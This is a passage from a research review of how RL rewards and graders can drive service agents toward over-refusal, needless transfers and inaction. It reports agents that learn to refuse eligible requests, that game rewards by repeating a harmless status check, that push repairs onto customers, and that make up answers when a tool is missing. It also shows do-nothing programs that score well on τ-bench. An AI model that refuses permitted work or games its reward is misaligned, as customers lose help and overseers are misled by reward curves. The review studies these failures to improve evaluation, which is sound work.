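The repair that Che and colleagues propose takes refusing out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which is *proper*: a model that is right 70% of the time does best by reporting 0.7. Only at deployment does the developer apply a threshold, so that users see an answer if c is above 0.82, say, and a refusal otherwise.

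The push on the reported confidence is 2(q − c), which vanishes only when the report is accurate, so no gate can close and cut off the signal. The reward for correctness is still needed. With the Brier score alone, a well-calibrated model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.79, but it could score a perfect 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Setting α above 1 removes the incentive to answer wrongly, and the experiments use α = 2. Damani and colleagues had already trained models on correctness plus a Brier score, and the analysis of the gate helps explain why that combination should be safer than rewarding abstention directly.

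This training raised the share of questions the smaller model would answer at deployment from 47% to 78–81%, on the same mix of questions that had made it stop answering. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of its confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model ended up answering 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05, again in a single run.

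These are good results, but they rely on a simple linear probe that reads confidence from the model's internal state. The researchers didn't test whether the model could state its confidence in words. A poor probe can itself cause over-refusal. At the start, the smaller model's probe cleared only 47% of a set of questions that the model gets right over 90% of the time. The method also depends on keeping the threshold out of training. When the researchers made the score constant for any confidence below the threshold, the dead zone returned in simulation.

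### Why three-valued rewards have worked

TruthRL, a training method that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It reduced hallucination without causing refusals to grow unchecked, so it looks at first like a counterexample.

Che and colleagues point out that its penalty is already 1, so GRPO's effective penalty changes nothing. The threshold is 0.5 either way, and *TIAR* (2026), which presents a related method, derives the same value. With a penalty of 1, answering everything loses score only if the model gets more than half of its training questions wrong. Curating the questions, or supplying documents with them, can easily keep the model's accuracy above half. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, a model that was right 55% of the time on average behaved well at λ = 1 and refused everything at λ = 4.5.

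This explanation is plausible, but Che and colleagues didn't check it against TruthRL's training data. A penalty of 1 also doesn't guarantee that training on hard questions will avoid collapse. On AA-Omniscience, a factual test that scores answers the same way, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero when it launched in 2025. A developer who trained on questions that difficult could well meet the first condition for collapse.

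### From question answering to customer service

A service agent can refuse in any wording, at any turn and after any number of look-ups, so there may be no single decision point that training can push toward refusal. Che and colleagues' models chose between two designated tokens, and nobody has tested the mechanism on free-form refusals. A transfer is closer to the tested case because the agent makes it by calling one named tool. If the mechanism carries over to service agents, it is more likely to appear as reflexive escalation than as blanket denial.

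The first condition takes a slightly different form here because an outcome grader rewards correct refusals. Refusing everything must now score higher than attempting everything. By the arithmetic in the previous section, an agent that executes 60% of eligible requests correctly meets this condition on τ-bench's airline tasks at any penalty, but on the shop tasks only when the penalty λ is above 8.4. On the airline tasks, the reward curve would level off at about 0.38 instead of zero, which would look even more like success.

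GRPO changes this comparison because it divides by the standard deviation of a task's scores. In the simple payoff table, rollouts of an eligible task can score only 1 or 0, and rollouts of an ineligible task only 1 or −λ. With only two possible scores, the division cancels the gap between them, so λ = 1 and λ = 10 give the same advantages, even when attempts are common. The size of the penalty matters again once rollouts of one task can earn three or more scores, for instance because the grader gives partial credit or counts each violation separately.

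If λ cancels, the task mix determines whether an agent that treats all requests alike moves towards attempting or refusing. When attempts are rare, a success and a violation get equal and opposite advantages, and a failed attempt at an eligible request gets none. A hundred attempts on the shop tasks would produce about 56 successes and 6 violations, which would push the agent back towards attempting. A hundred attempts on the airline tasks would produce 37 successes and 38 violations, so an agent that had learned to refuse would get almost no push either way.

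The customer's record often settles whether a request is eligible, so a service agent has a much clearer signal to learn from than a model answering trivia, which has only a vague sense of whether it knows a fact. An agent that opens the reservation could learn to treat a booking made 21 hours ago differently from one made 45 hours ago before the habit of refusing takes hold. But if it learns to refuse at the customer's first message, it never sees the booking time that would separate the two cases.

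The confidence-report repair would need some adapting. In a simulation, an agent can safely attempt every cancellation and report how sure it is that the policy allows each one. It would need to report this separately from how likely it is to carry out the request correctly, since a forbidden cancellation is worse than a botched one. An agent that attempts every cancellation would also get no practice at explaining a refusal to an unhappy customer, so a developer would have to train that another way.

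### Training runs that collapsed

At least one tool-using agent has collapsed into refusing almost everything. Zhang and colleagues trained this search agent without worked examples and gave it a small reward for abstaining. That run had no penalty for errors, so the penalty in Che and colleagues' account can't be the cause. Zhang and colleagues think the agent collapsed because refusing is much easier than carrying out a search in several steps.

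GRPO's normalisation probably contributed. Early in training, a typical group might contain seven wrong answers and one refusal. The refusal then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, whether abstaining earns 0.05 or 0.8. If abstaining earns no reward, the refusal's advantage is zero. That would explain the jump from 2% refusals to 99.9%. Worked examples help because they put correct answers, worth a full point, into the groups from the start.

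The task mix affected these agents too. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, with no special reward for abstaining, the agent trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, while the one that had started from worked examples refused 2%.

No published training run appears to show a customer service agent coming to refuse nearly every customer. The nearest case is Li and Shi's airline agent, which stopped making the risky calls within a few iterations. Other service agents have been trained without a similar collapse. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent at Amazon on shop tasks with unreliable tools. The agent's escalation rate rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after the researchers added episodes in which every route to a solution was blocked, so some of that increase was appropriate. They deliberately gave no reward for abstaining,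 in case it taught the agent to stop early. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, a support agent rewarded only for factual precision gave a text answer to 77.6% of requests, slightly below the 81.2% under rewards that also counted coverage.

Neither run subtracted a penalty for violations, so they provide little evidence about what a large λ would do. Chen and colleagues' run does show that a KL anchor can prevent other kinds of collapse. Without it, their agent began repeating the same actions within 25 to 30 iterations.

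Tool-using agents have also collapsed in ways other than refusal. The slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* (2026) was trained without a KL anchor. It lost points for failed actions and gained 0.01 for each successful one. At step 200 it completed 96% of its presentations. By step 1,000 it made no slides and spent all 35 turns calling a status check that always succeeded, yet its mean reward had risen from −0.95 to around −0.1. The reward curve was misleading in the same way as the one in Che and colleagues' analysis, but this agent was repeating a harmless action rather than refusing.

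*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a small model that lost the required format and ended up producing almost empty tool calls. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), tool use by an agent answering questions about images fell from about 20% to 2%, while its accuracy rose. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found that early gains in reward on τ²-bench's telephone tasks came largely from getting the customer to carry out the repairs.

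Training can also make an agent less likely to refuse. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested tool-using agents that had been rewarded in training as if every task had a solution. When a necessary tool was missing, the agents trained by reinforcement learning often noted that it was unavailable but made up an answer anyway.

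## Refusing eligible requests when the grader pays for inaction

Training can teach an agent to refuse everybody only if refusing gets enough reward. A developer can measure this reward before training, most simply by scoring a program that does nothing. On τ-bench's airline tasks, such a program scored higher than GPT-4o.

### An empty reply on τ-bench

When the agent should refuse, τ-bench's database check passes as long as nothing changes, even if the agent never finds out what the customer wants.

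*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes a task in which a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. The task lists no information that the agent's messages must contain, so the check on those messages passes automatically. An empty reply therefore gets full marks, and so would the same one-line apology to every customer.

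The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 7 of the 115 shop tasks (6%). GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. A second test program, which output all the data it could reach, passed one more airline task (40%) and four more shop tasks (9.6%). Those extra tasks require the agent to give some information, but the grader only searches the agent's messages for the right string, which can be as short as "4".

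These scores don't fall under τ-bench's stricter metric, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task k times in a row. Most agents do worse as k rises because they succeed on some attempts and fail on others. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so it scores 38% for any k.

GPT-4o's score of 35% is an average of 17.5 tasks passed, fewer than the 19 that an empty reply passes. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether GPT-4o completed any changes to a booking.

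The airline and the shop use the same grader, but an empty reply scores higher on the airline tasks because the test's designers deliberately made a much larger share of them impossible. Most shop customers, like the one with the water bottle, ask for something the agent can do, so the agent has to change the database to pass. If a developer added many ineligible requests to the shop, an empty reply would score well there too.

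### What an agent could learn from these tasks

The do-nothing result shows a flaw in a test. Both test programs followed fixed scripts without any training, so any effect on training is inferred from how training uses scores to update a model.

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for the 45-hour booking, which the agent must not cancel. In two, the agent wrongly cancels. In two more, it opens the reservation, checks the booking time and explains why it can't cancel. In the other four, it refuses straight away. The six refusals all score 1 and get an advantage of +0.58, while the two cancellations get −1.73. The update correctly discourages cancelling, but it reinforces the careless refusals as much as the careful ones. Since careless refusals are shorter and more common in this group, the agent may well come to favour them.

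Refusing an eligible request, such as the 21-hour booking, scores 0, so training on τ-bench doesn't inevitably produce blanket denial. Blanket denial becomes likely when the agent can't yet distinguish eligible requests from ineligible ones.

A trained agent might also learn to refuse based on what the customer claims instead of what the reservation shows. In τ²-bench, some of the customers whom the agent must refuse say that a colleague promised them an exception or that somebody has already approved the cancellation. If such claims appear mostly in ineligible requests, an agent that refuses anyone who mentions an earlier promise would score well in training. It would then refuse a real customer who has an eligible booking and was really promised something. Nobody appears to have tested for this habit.

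### Whether later versions closed the gap

The flaw applies to the version of τ-bench that the study assessed, and the researchers warn that later revisions may give different results. τ²-bench has checks on actions and messages that could catch an idle agent, but *A Matter of TASTE* reports that the main reward for most tasks leaves them out. When a refusal task relies on the database check alone, a canned refusal still earns full marks.

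A stricter rule about how conversations end would help only a little. For example, giving 0 to any conversation that reaches the turn limit would catch a silent agent whose customer keeps asking for help, but not an agent that refuses in one line and lets the customer leave. Doing nothing should earn credit less often on the telephone tasks, since the customer usually has a fault that somebody must repair. Nobody appears to have published a do-nothing agent's score on τ²-bench or τ³-bench, so it is unknown how much credit inaction still earns on them.

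Correcting a task's answer key changes which final database counts as right, but an empty reply still passes if the right outcome is still no change. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read transcripts of the airline tasks and found that task errors and ambiguities had led the test to understate frontier agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. The original test could therefore underrate capable agents, in addition to giving idle ones too much credit.

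### Compliance without completion

The same problem is clearer when a test measures compliance by the absence of forbidden actions, because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect compliance score.

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested sixteen AI systems on 555 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, money transfers and appointment changes. For 165 of the tasks, the grader includes at least one negative check, which fails if the agent tries a forbidden action, supplies forbidden details such as another customer's identifier, or changes a protected record. Most of these 165 tasks also require the agent to do something.

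| Outcome of the 2,640 trials on these tasks | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every negative check and completed the task | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Passed every negative check but failed another requirement | 644 | 24.4% |
| Failed a negative check | 232 | 8.8% |

A developer who looked only at the negative checks would see 91.2% compliance and miss that in about a quarter of the trials the system complied but still failed the task. On the 390 tasks without negative checks, the systems succeeded 82.1% of the time. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so caution about the rules may not explain the whole difference in success.

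A high compliance rate can mislead, as the results for individual systems show. Nemotron Super 3 120B made the fewest tool calls, about two per task, and had the highest compliance, passing the negative checks on 157 of the 165 tasks, but it completed only 98. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the negative checks on 153 tasks and completed 125. Nemotron would rank first by compliance even though it failed 59 tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 28 for Claude. Claude's result also shows that an agent can complete more tasks with little loss of compliance.

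Banerjee and colleagues don't separate refusals from errors of execution among the 644 compliant failures, and their other results don't show how many were refusals. The best clue comes from a separate set of runs with six agents, covering tasks with and without negative checks. In 252 of those conversations, a judge accepted what the agent told the customer, but the agent still failed the task. In 206 of the 252, the agent had left out a required action or repeated it too few times.

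Not all 644 failures are over-refusals, because a missing action often isn't a refusal. In one of these conversations, GPT-5.5 took two payments, sent two receipts and awarded the loyalty points, but failed because it never wrote the two required entries in the audit log.

Someone would have to read the transcripts to find the split. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should do this routinely. They cite earlier work that distinguishes hard refusals, in which a model declines outright, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. Searching the transcripts for apologies would find only the hard refusals.

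An agent can also comply with a policy because it never had the chance to break it. In CRM-Agent-Bench, a router gives the agent a limited set of tools at each turn. Banerjee and colleagues checked 2,176 runs on tasks that restrict a particular tool or how the agent may use it. In 42.6% of them, the agent never had access to a restricted tool, so these runs are weak evidence of whether it would have obeyed the restriction.

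A grader that only checks whether the database changed can miss attempted violations as well as lazy refusals. In one task, a customer asks to move somebody else's appointment and claims to have permission. Thirteen of the sixteen systems tried to release the appointment, and the booking system blocked all 19 attempts. A database comparison would count these runs as correct refusals. The judge of the agents' messages accepted 12 of the 13, and only the check on attempted actions caught all 13.

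### Refusals that spread through a conversation

Most tests present one request at a time, but a customer may make several, and an agent's earlier actions can influence its later ones. Sun, Liu and Weng measured this effect in seven open-weight models (*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, 2026). They filled the conversation history with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, then gave the model an ordinary task that it should carry out. The table shows how often the model refused that task.

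| Model | No earlier refusals | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 18.1% | 19.1% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

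Over-refusal rose in every model. The increase was very small in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the two Llama models went from almost never refusing to refusing about one task in seven or eight.

Earlier inaction can have a similar effect even if the agent never refused. Sun and colleagues also filled the history with ordinary requests, but replaced the agent's work with agreeable phrases such as "Sure, I can help." After 20 such exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a tool-use test fell from 79% to 50%. When the model had completed the 20 earlier tasks, its accuracy rose from 80% to 87%. Sun and colleagues suggest the model learns from the agreeable replies that it can answer a request without calling a tool.

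These were general tool-using agents, and the requests they had refused were harmful ones, such as sending money to a suspicious account. A customer service agent refuses a late cancellation for a much milder reason, so the figures may not carry over to customer service. A single earlier refusal added at most 2.4 percentage points, so the effect probably matters more for an agent that keeps many past dialogues in its context than for one that starts afresh with each customer. A developer can test for the effect by placing an eligible request after one or more ineligible ones.

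In the same study, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. When a conversation opened with a harmful request, the model acted safely 91% of the time, up from 44%. But its score on multi-step tool tasks fell from 64% to 17%, because it had largely stopped calling tools. A developer who measured only harmful actions would have missed this drop and considered the training a success. The study used written examples rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows that a model can learn inaction even when its training data include plenty of ordinary tool use.

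### Repairing the grader

The easiest fix is to run the do-nothing agent before training and inspect every task it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes this step in a checklist for test designers. Of the ten benchmarks the paper assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, got credit for reporting any trivial baseline, and that baseline was a search engine.

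Developers should test a grader with more than an empty reply, because it might reject silence and still accept a canned refusal. They should also try three programs that don't need a trained model: one that sends every customer the same apology, one that transfers every customer at once, and one that recites all the data it can find. They should report these programs' scores next to the trained agent's, separately for tasks that require a change to the database and tasks that don't.

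An idle agent can still pass some tasks when a language model judges the answers. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, some tasks have no valid answer, and the judge accepted an empty reply as correct. A do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of the tasks.

The next fix is to require evidence that the agent looked up the facts before refusing. For the 45-hour booking, the grader would check that the agent opened the reservation and so could have seen the booking time. It shouldn't require one sequence of calls, because there may be several sensible ways to find the same fact. Banerjee and colleagues generally let an agent make other calls between the required ones.

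However, a look-up alone is weak evidence that the agent helped the customer. In one of their earlier runs, a customer only wanted to know the status of an order. Grok 4.6 made the required look-up and retrieved the status, "Delivered", but never told the customer. Instead, it kept asking for a PIN, which the simulator had made up, and tried to verify it 18 times before the run hit its time limit.

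The grader should therefore also require the correct reason for a refusal. "I'm unable to help with that" would fail for the 45-hour booking. A passing reply would explain that the 24-hour window has closed and that no other grounds for cancelling apply. In one CRM-Agent-Bench task built this way, a customer wants to transfer money out of a frozen account. To pass, the agent must make the required calls in the right order, explain the problem, leave the balances unchanged and never attempt the transfer.

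Requirements like these prevent an agent from scoring well on the benchmark by doing nothing. An agent that took no action would pass the negative checks on all 165 tasks that have them, but it could complete at most 26 of the 555 tasks (4.7%), because the other 529 require at least one action.

Checking reasons usually requires a language model as a judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the reward. Banerjee and colleagues had two people rate each of 108 replies that their judge had already graded. The judge never passed a reply that both people failed, but it failed 4 of the 58 that both passed. Errors like these would reduce an agent's reward for good refusals without rewarding bad ones. The researchers deliberately included many failures in the sample, so these counts don't give the judge's overall error rate. An agent in training might also find phrases that fool the judge, which a test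 on ordinary replies wouldn't reveal.

The judge is given only the instructions, the grading criteria and the agent's messages, so it can't distinguish a reason the agent found in the record from a correct guess. An agent that opens every reservation and then always cites the 24-hour window as its reason for refusing would satisfy both requirements for the 45-hour booking. To catch this agent, the developer also needs the other half of the matched pair, the 21-hour booking, where the same reply is false and the database should have changed.

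With both requirements in place, only the two careful refusals in the group of eight rollouts score 1, so they get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update now favours opening the reservation. But a careless refusal scores the same as a forbidden cancellation, which does more harm. To score them differently, the developer has to give the careless refusal part of a point or subtract a violation penalty for the cancellation.

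## Transferring hard cases to a human

An agent loses a point whenever it refuses an eligible request, so transferring the customer looks safer. An agent that transfers doesn't change the booking record, so it can't cancel the wrong booking, and it tells the customer nothing false. A supervisor reading the transcript will probably think the agent knew its limits. A needless transfer breaches the airline's policy, but a check for forbidden cancellations won't detect it.

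When an agent transfers a case, a human colleague has to read the conversation and take over while the customer waits. The agent's reward doesn't include either person's time.

### Telling a good transfer from a bad one

A transfer is right if the case needed a human, which gives four possible results.

| | Agent transfers | Agent keeps the case |
|---|---|---|
| Case needs a human (the customer has flown the outbound leg) | Correct transfer | Under-escalation |
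| Case doesn't need a human (the 21-hour or 45-hour booking) | Unwarranted transfer | The agent cancels or refuses by itself |

As with refusals, the overall rate reveals little, so developers need the transfer rate for each row separately.

The grader must first determine which row a case belongs to. Sometimes a program can check this against the record, for example by looking up whether the customer has flown part of the trip. Other grounds for a transfer, such as a stalled dispute, require judgement. Developers often leave that judgement to a language model, which can be inconsistent about transfers.

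*MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), from the company Sprinklr, tested agents on telecom and retail tasks from τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges. In some telecom tasks, a PIN lock on the SIM card causes the fault. The agent can't remove the lock, so it should identify the problem and transfer the customer to a human. Both judges gave contradictory verdicts on similar conversations under identical prompts. In one verdict, the agent got credit for finding the cause and transferring appropriately, but in another it failed because a human had to finish the job. Adding an instruction that locked SIM cards must go to a human settled two of the disputed cases, but three others still got split verdicts.

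GPT-5 was a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1. It passed most transfers, including some it should have failed, because it judged that the agent had tried everything. Its pass rates on the telephone tasks were up to 17 percentage points higher. Purwar and Choudhary were testing agents rather than training them, and they document only a handful of SIM cases. In training, though, a lenient judge would reward an agent for transferring a case after a few troubleshooting steps, and a strict one would teach it to keep cases it can't solve. The errors also fall mostly on the hardest tasks, since those most often need a transfer.

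A precise rule makes the judge's job easier. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) builds a set of 371 support dialogues around one rule: the agent should escalate if the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A message that adds a new question or detail doesn't count. The judge decides whether the agent's final reply followed the rule, escalating if it applied and not otherwise.

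With the rule in the prompt, the small model GPT-5.4-nano was right 56% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%, and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort 89%. Mazza and Levi's method turns the rule into a short program that sends a model several narrow questions and combines the answers in code. This raised GPT-5.4-nano to 82%, and the same kind of program reached 91% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

An error rate of about 10% can still affect training. If a grader wrongly approves one needless transfer in ten, needless transfers earn 0.1 on average. By the transfer threshold worked out earlier, with s = 0.6, that is enough to make transferring the best choice in some doubtful cases at λ = 10, but not at λ = 2.

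### T-Tech's referral agent

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, a paper from T-Tech, gives an unusually detailed account of a reward with explicit rules for transfers. T-Tech's agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations.

The agent has seven tools for looking things up and none for changing a record. After the customer's latest message, it may look things up and then chooses one of four outcomes:

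- an answer;
- a clarifying question;
- a handoff to a human operator;
- an exit, which returns the conversation to general routing because the customer has changed the subject or made no usable request.

The agent should transfer the customer to a human if the customer asks for one, if the request needs authority or actions the agent lacks, or if a dispute remains unresolved. It shouldn't transfer a question just because it is difficult if it can answer it from its sources.

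The researchers first compared two simple rewards. *Precision* measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer. *Coverage* measures how much of the human operator's original reply the answer reproduces, counting only claims that the agent's own sources can confirm. They also combined the two in an F₁ score, which is low if either is low.

Each version was tested on 500 conversations that an older bot had failed to complete and a human operator had handled. In the next table, "flagged answers" are text answers that a judge found to contain a hallucination or break a response rule. "Intent match" is the share of outcomes, including handoffs, that met the customer's need.

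| Reward | Flagged answers | Intent match | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F₁ of both | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F₁ plus a bonus for retrieval | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding precision alone led to fewer text answers and a lower intent match than rewarding F₁. The researchers read this as evasion, since an agent can avoid unsupported claims by replying briefly, skipping part of the request or deferring to a human. The figures are better evidence of brief or incomplete replies than of deferring to a human. The precision-trained agent gave text answers more often than the untrained model did, yet its intent match was 27 points lower. At least 16% of all its outcomes were text answers that missed the customer's need,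 even if every outcome without a text answer missed it too. The researchers don't report how many handoffs this agent made.

Adding a small bonus for consulting the relevant parts of the knowledge base produced the largest fall in text answers, from 81.2% to 70.0%. The bonus was meant to stop the agent from answering from memory, and it doesn't directly favour handing cases to a human.

Filtering the training data shifted another version of the agent more clearly towards exits. This version was trained to imitate GPT-5.5 on past conversations. Removing examples with hallucinated answers cut the share of flagged answers from 19.5% to 13.6%, but text answers also fell, from 70.5% to 60.2%. Exits rose from 15.2% to 22.9%, while handoffs stayed at about 11%. The filter never removed a handoff or an exit, so these made up a larger share of the remaining examples, and the agent learned to exit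 more often without being rewarded for it.

### When a handoff earns a reward

T-Tech's GRPO reward gives a handoff or an exit a score of zero unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the customer's last message matches a keyword pattern for requesting an operator. The second is that the case required no knowledge-base lookup and none of the eight rollouts opened the customer's records, which is a rough test of whether the agent had anything to look up.

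The final reward adds a comparison between rollouts of the same case. An eligible handoff earns less if another rollout gave a text answer that scored higher. This comparison takes little compute and helps check whether the case needed a human, because one good answer in eight attempts suggests that the agent could have handled it.

The researchers don't give the size of the reduction, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose seven rollouts hand off and score 0.6 each, while one answers and scores 0.8. The answer's score is 0.175 above the group's mean. If the reduction lowers each handoff's score to 0.3, the answer's score is 0.44 above the mean, so the push towards answering is 2.5 times as strong. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this effect, but T-Tech's version of GRPO leaves out that step.

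The eligibility conditions exclude some handoffs that T-Tech's own guidelines call for. If a customer needs a correction that only an operator can make but doesn't ask for an operator, the agent should hand off. But some rollout will probably open the customer's record to see what is wrong, which makes a handoff ineligible, so the handoff scores zero.

A text reply to the same customer can earn much more. The final reward is

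$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + b\big) \times w$$

where p is precision and c is coverage, adjusted for whether the reply meets the customer's need. The retrieval bonus, b, is at most 0.2, and w reduces the reward for broken rules and for overlong or malformed output. If the request is unanswerable and the agent honestly says so, c counts as at least 0.5. A fully precise refusal can therefore earn 0.65 before penalties. In this case, telling the customer that the agent can't make the correction pays better than passing them to somebody who can.

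In the offline test, the final agent gave text answers in 88.9% of conversations and asked a question, handed off or exited in the other 11.1%. GPT-5.5 chose one of those three outcomes in 28% of the same conversations and had a higher intent match, at 86.0%. Some of the final agent's extra answers may therefore have gone to customers who needed a human.

No experiment varied only the handoff rules, so how much they contributed to the final result is unknown. The largest increase in text answers, from 78.2% to 89.3%, came when ten specific checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need replaced a general compliance score.

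### The trial with real customers

T-Tech then ran an eight-day randomised test comparing the new agent with its existing bot, which followed a scripted tree of options. The new agent handled 17,745 conversations and the old bot 17,552.

| | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per conversation | 110 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
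| Customer made contact again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Customer asked for an operator | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Mean satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Expert reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments from the new agent, below T-Tech's limit of 5%. The small drop in satisfaction wasn't statistically significant.

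Two results suggest that the closure rate didn't rise simply because the agent escalated too little and customers gave up, which also counts as closing a conversation. Customers came back less often, and about as many asked for an operator as before.

The share of conversations that reached an operator fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but operator time averaged over all conversations fell by only 34%. If operators spent time only on the conversations that reached them, each one took about 6.3 minutes, up from 5.0. The agent was probably resolving the easier cases and passing on the harder ones, though poor handovers could also have slowed the operators down.

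The gains can't be credited to the handoff rules, because the test compared a whole new system with a scripted bot. In an earlier nine-day trial, GPT-5.5, which T-Tech hadn't trained, closed 85.2% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for T-Tech's final agent. The agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5 closed 82.2%, although it had given text answers much less often in the offline test. The text-answer rate on old conversations is therefore a poor guide to how many new ones will reach a human. The imitation agent's critical error rate was 3.1%, compared with 0.9% for the final agent.

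### What a transfer should cost

Operations researchers study the same decision in human call centres. The first person to handle a request, whom they call the *gatekeeper*, passes some cases to a more expensive expert. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a gatekeeper who works through an ordered list of possible solutions, each with a known duration and chance of success. After each failure, the gatekeeper can try the next solution or transfer the customer. A *cold transfer* puts the customer in the expert's queue. In a *warm transfer*, the gatekeeper stays to brief the expert, which takes longer but saves some of the expert's time.

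Without queues or later attempts, the choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let C be the cost of a transfer, ρ the chance that the next attempt works, T its length in minutes and v the value of a minute of the agent's time. Another attempt is worthwhile if

$$\rho\, C > v\, T$$

Suppose a transfer costs $6 and another attempt would take four minutes, with a 30% chance of success. The attempt would save an average of $1.80 in transfer costs. A human agent's time would cost $2.00 at 50 cents a minute, so the human should transfer the case. An AI agent's time would cost four cents at one cent a minute, so the AI should try again.

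Dada and colleagues reach the same conclusion for chatbots. Their chatbot tries every solution on its list before transferring, because its time costs almost nothing. But the customer's time has value too, and if it is also worth 50 cents a minute, the AI agent in the example should transfer as well. Dada and colleagues account for the customer's time separately, by letting customers avoid a channel where they expect long waits or cold transfers.

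A grader that counts any transfer as a success distorts this comparison by effectively setting C to zero, so another attempt is never worth the time. Setting C too high leads the agent to keep the customer waiting through attempts that will probably fail.

The right penalty for a transfer also changes during the day. In the full model, if the gatekeeper should keep trying when an expert is free, it should also keep trying when none is available. A fixed reward for transferring gives the agent the same incentive whether the operators are idle or overwhelmed.

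Simple rules do nearly as well as complicated ones. Dada and colleagues generated millions of random cases and tested policies that transfer after a set number of failures, which depends on the queues. Such a policy was optimal in more than 95% of cases, and the average loss of profit was at most 0.006%. A grader could check compliance with such a rule largely by counting failed attempts.

### An early reward with a price for human help

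*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Maximal User Task Success* (Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos, 2019) used rewards to teach a small classifier when to transfer a restaurant-booking dialogue to a human. At each turn, the classifier chose whether a model or a human would reply. Choosing the human earned 1 point. Choosing the model earned 2 points if its reply was correct and −4 if it was wrong.

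If the model is right with probability q, its reply has an expected reward of 2q − 4(1 − q), which exceeds 1 when q is above 0.83. The researchers also tried a reward of 3 for a correct reply and −3 for a wrong one, which lowers the threshold to 0.67. They tested both reward settings on 1,000 dialogues, nearly all of which included customer behaviour missing from the model's training data. On its own, the model was right on 81.7% of turns but completed only 3.7% of dialogues without a mistake.

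| Points for human / correct / wrong | Threshold | Turns the model handled | Correct turns | Dialogues without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 / −4 | 0.83 | 64.1% | 96.3% | 54.5% |
| 1 / 3 / −3 | 0.67 | 70.3% | 94.7% | 43.5% |

With the lower threshold, the model turned to humans less often and made more mistakes, as the algebra predicts. In these runs, the model also learned from the human replies, so it improved as the test went on.

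Another set of runs kept the model fixed, so the classifier's selectivity can be calculated. Under the first reward, the model handled 52.0% of turns, and customers got a correct reply on 92.9% of all turns. The simulated human was never wrong, so every mistake came from the model. The classifier therefore transferred 61% of the turns the model would have got wrong, but also 45% of those it would have got right. Many of the transfers were unnecessary, although these figures include guesses the classifier made before it had learned much.

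The classifier didn't learn to transfer everything, even though with the fixed model, always choosing the human would have earned 1 point per turn and never choosing the human 0.90. This advantage resembles the first condition for collapse in Che and colleagues' analysis. But the classifier saw only 1,000 dialogues, so longer training might have ended differently.

Transfers in the simulation also took less human work than they do in practice. The human replied to a single turn and the model could then resume, whereas a service agent usually hands over the whole conversation. Rajendran and colleagues assumed that customers always reported correctly whether a reply was right.

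### Holding on for too long

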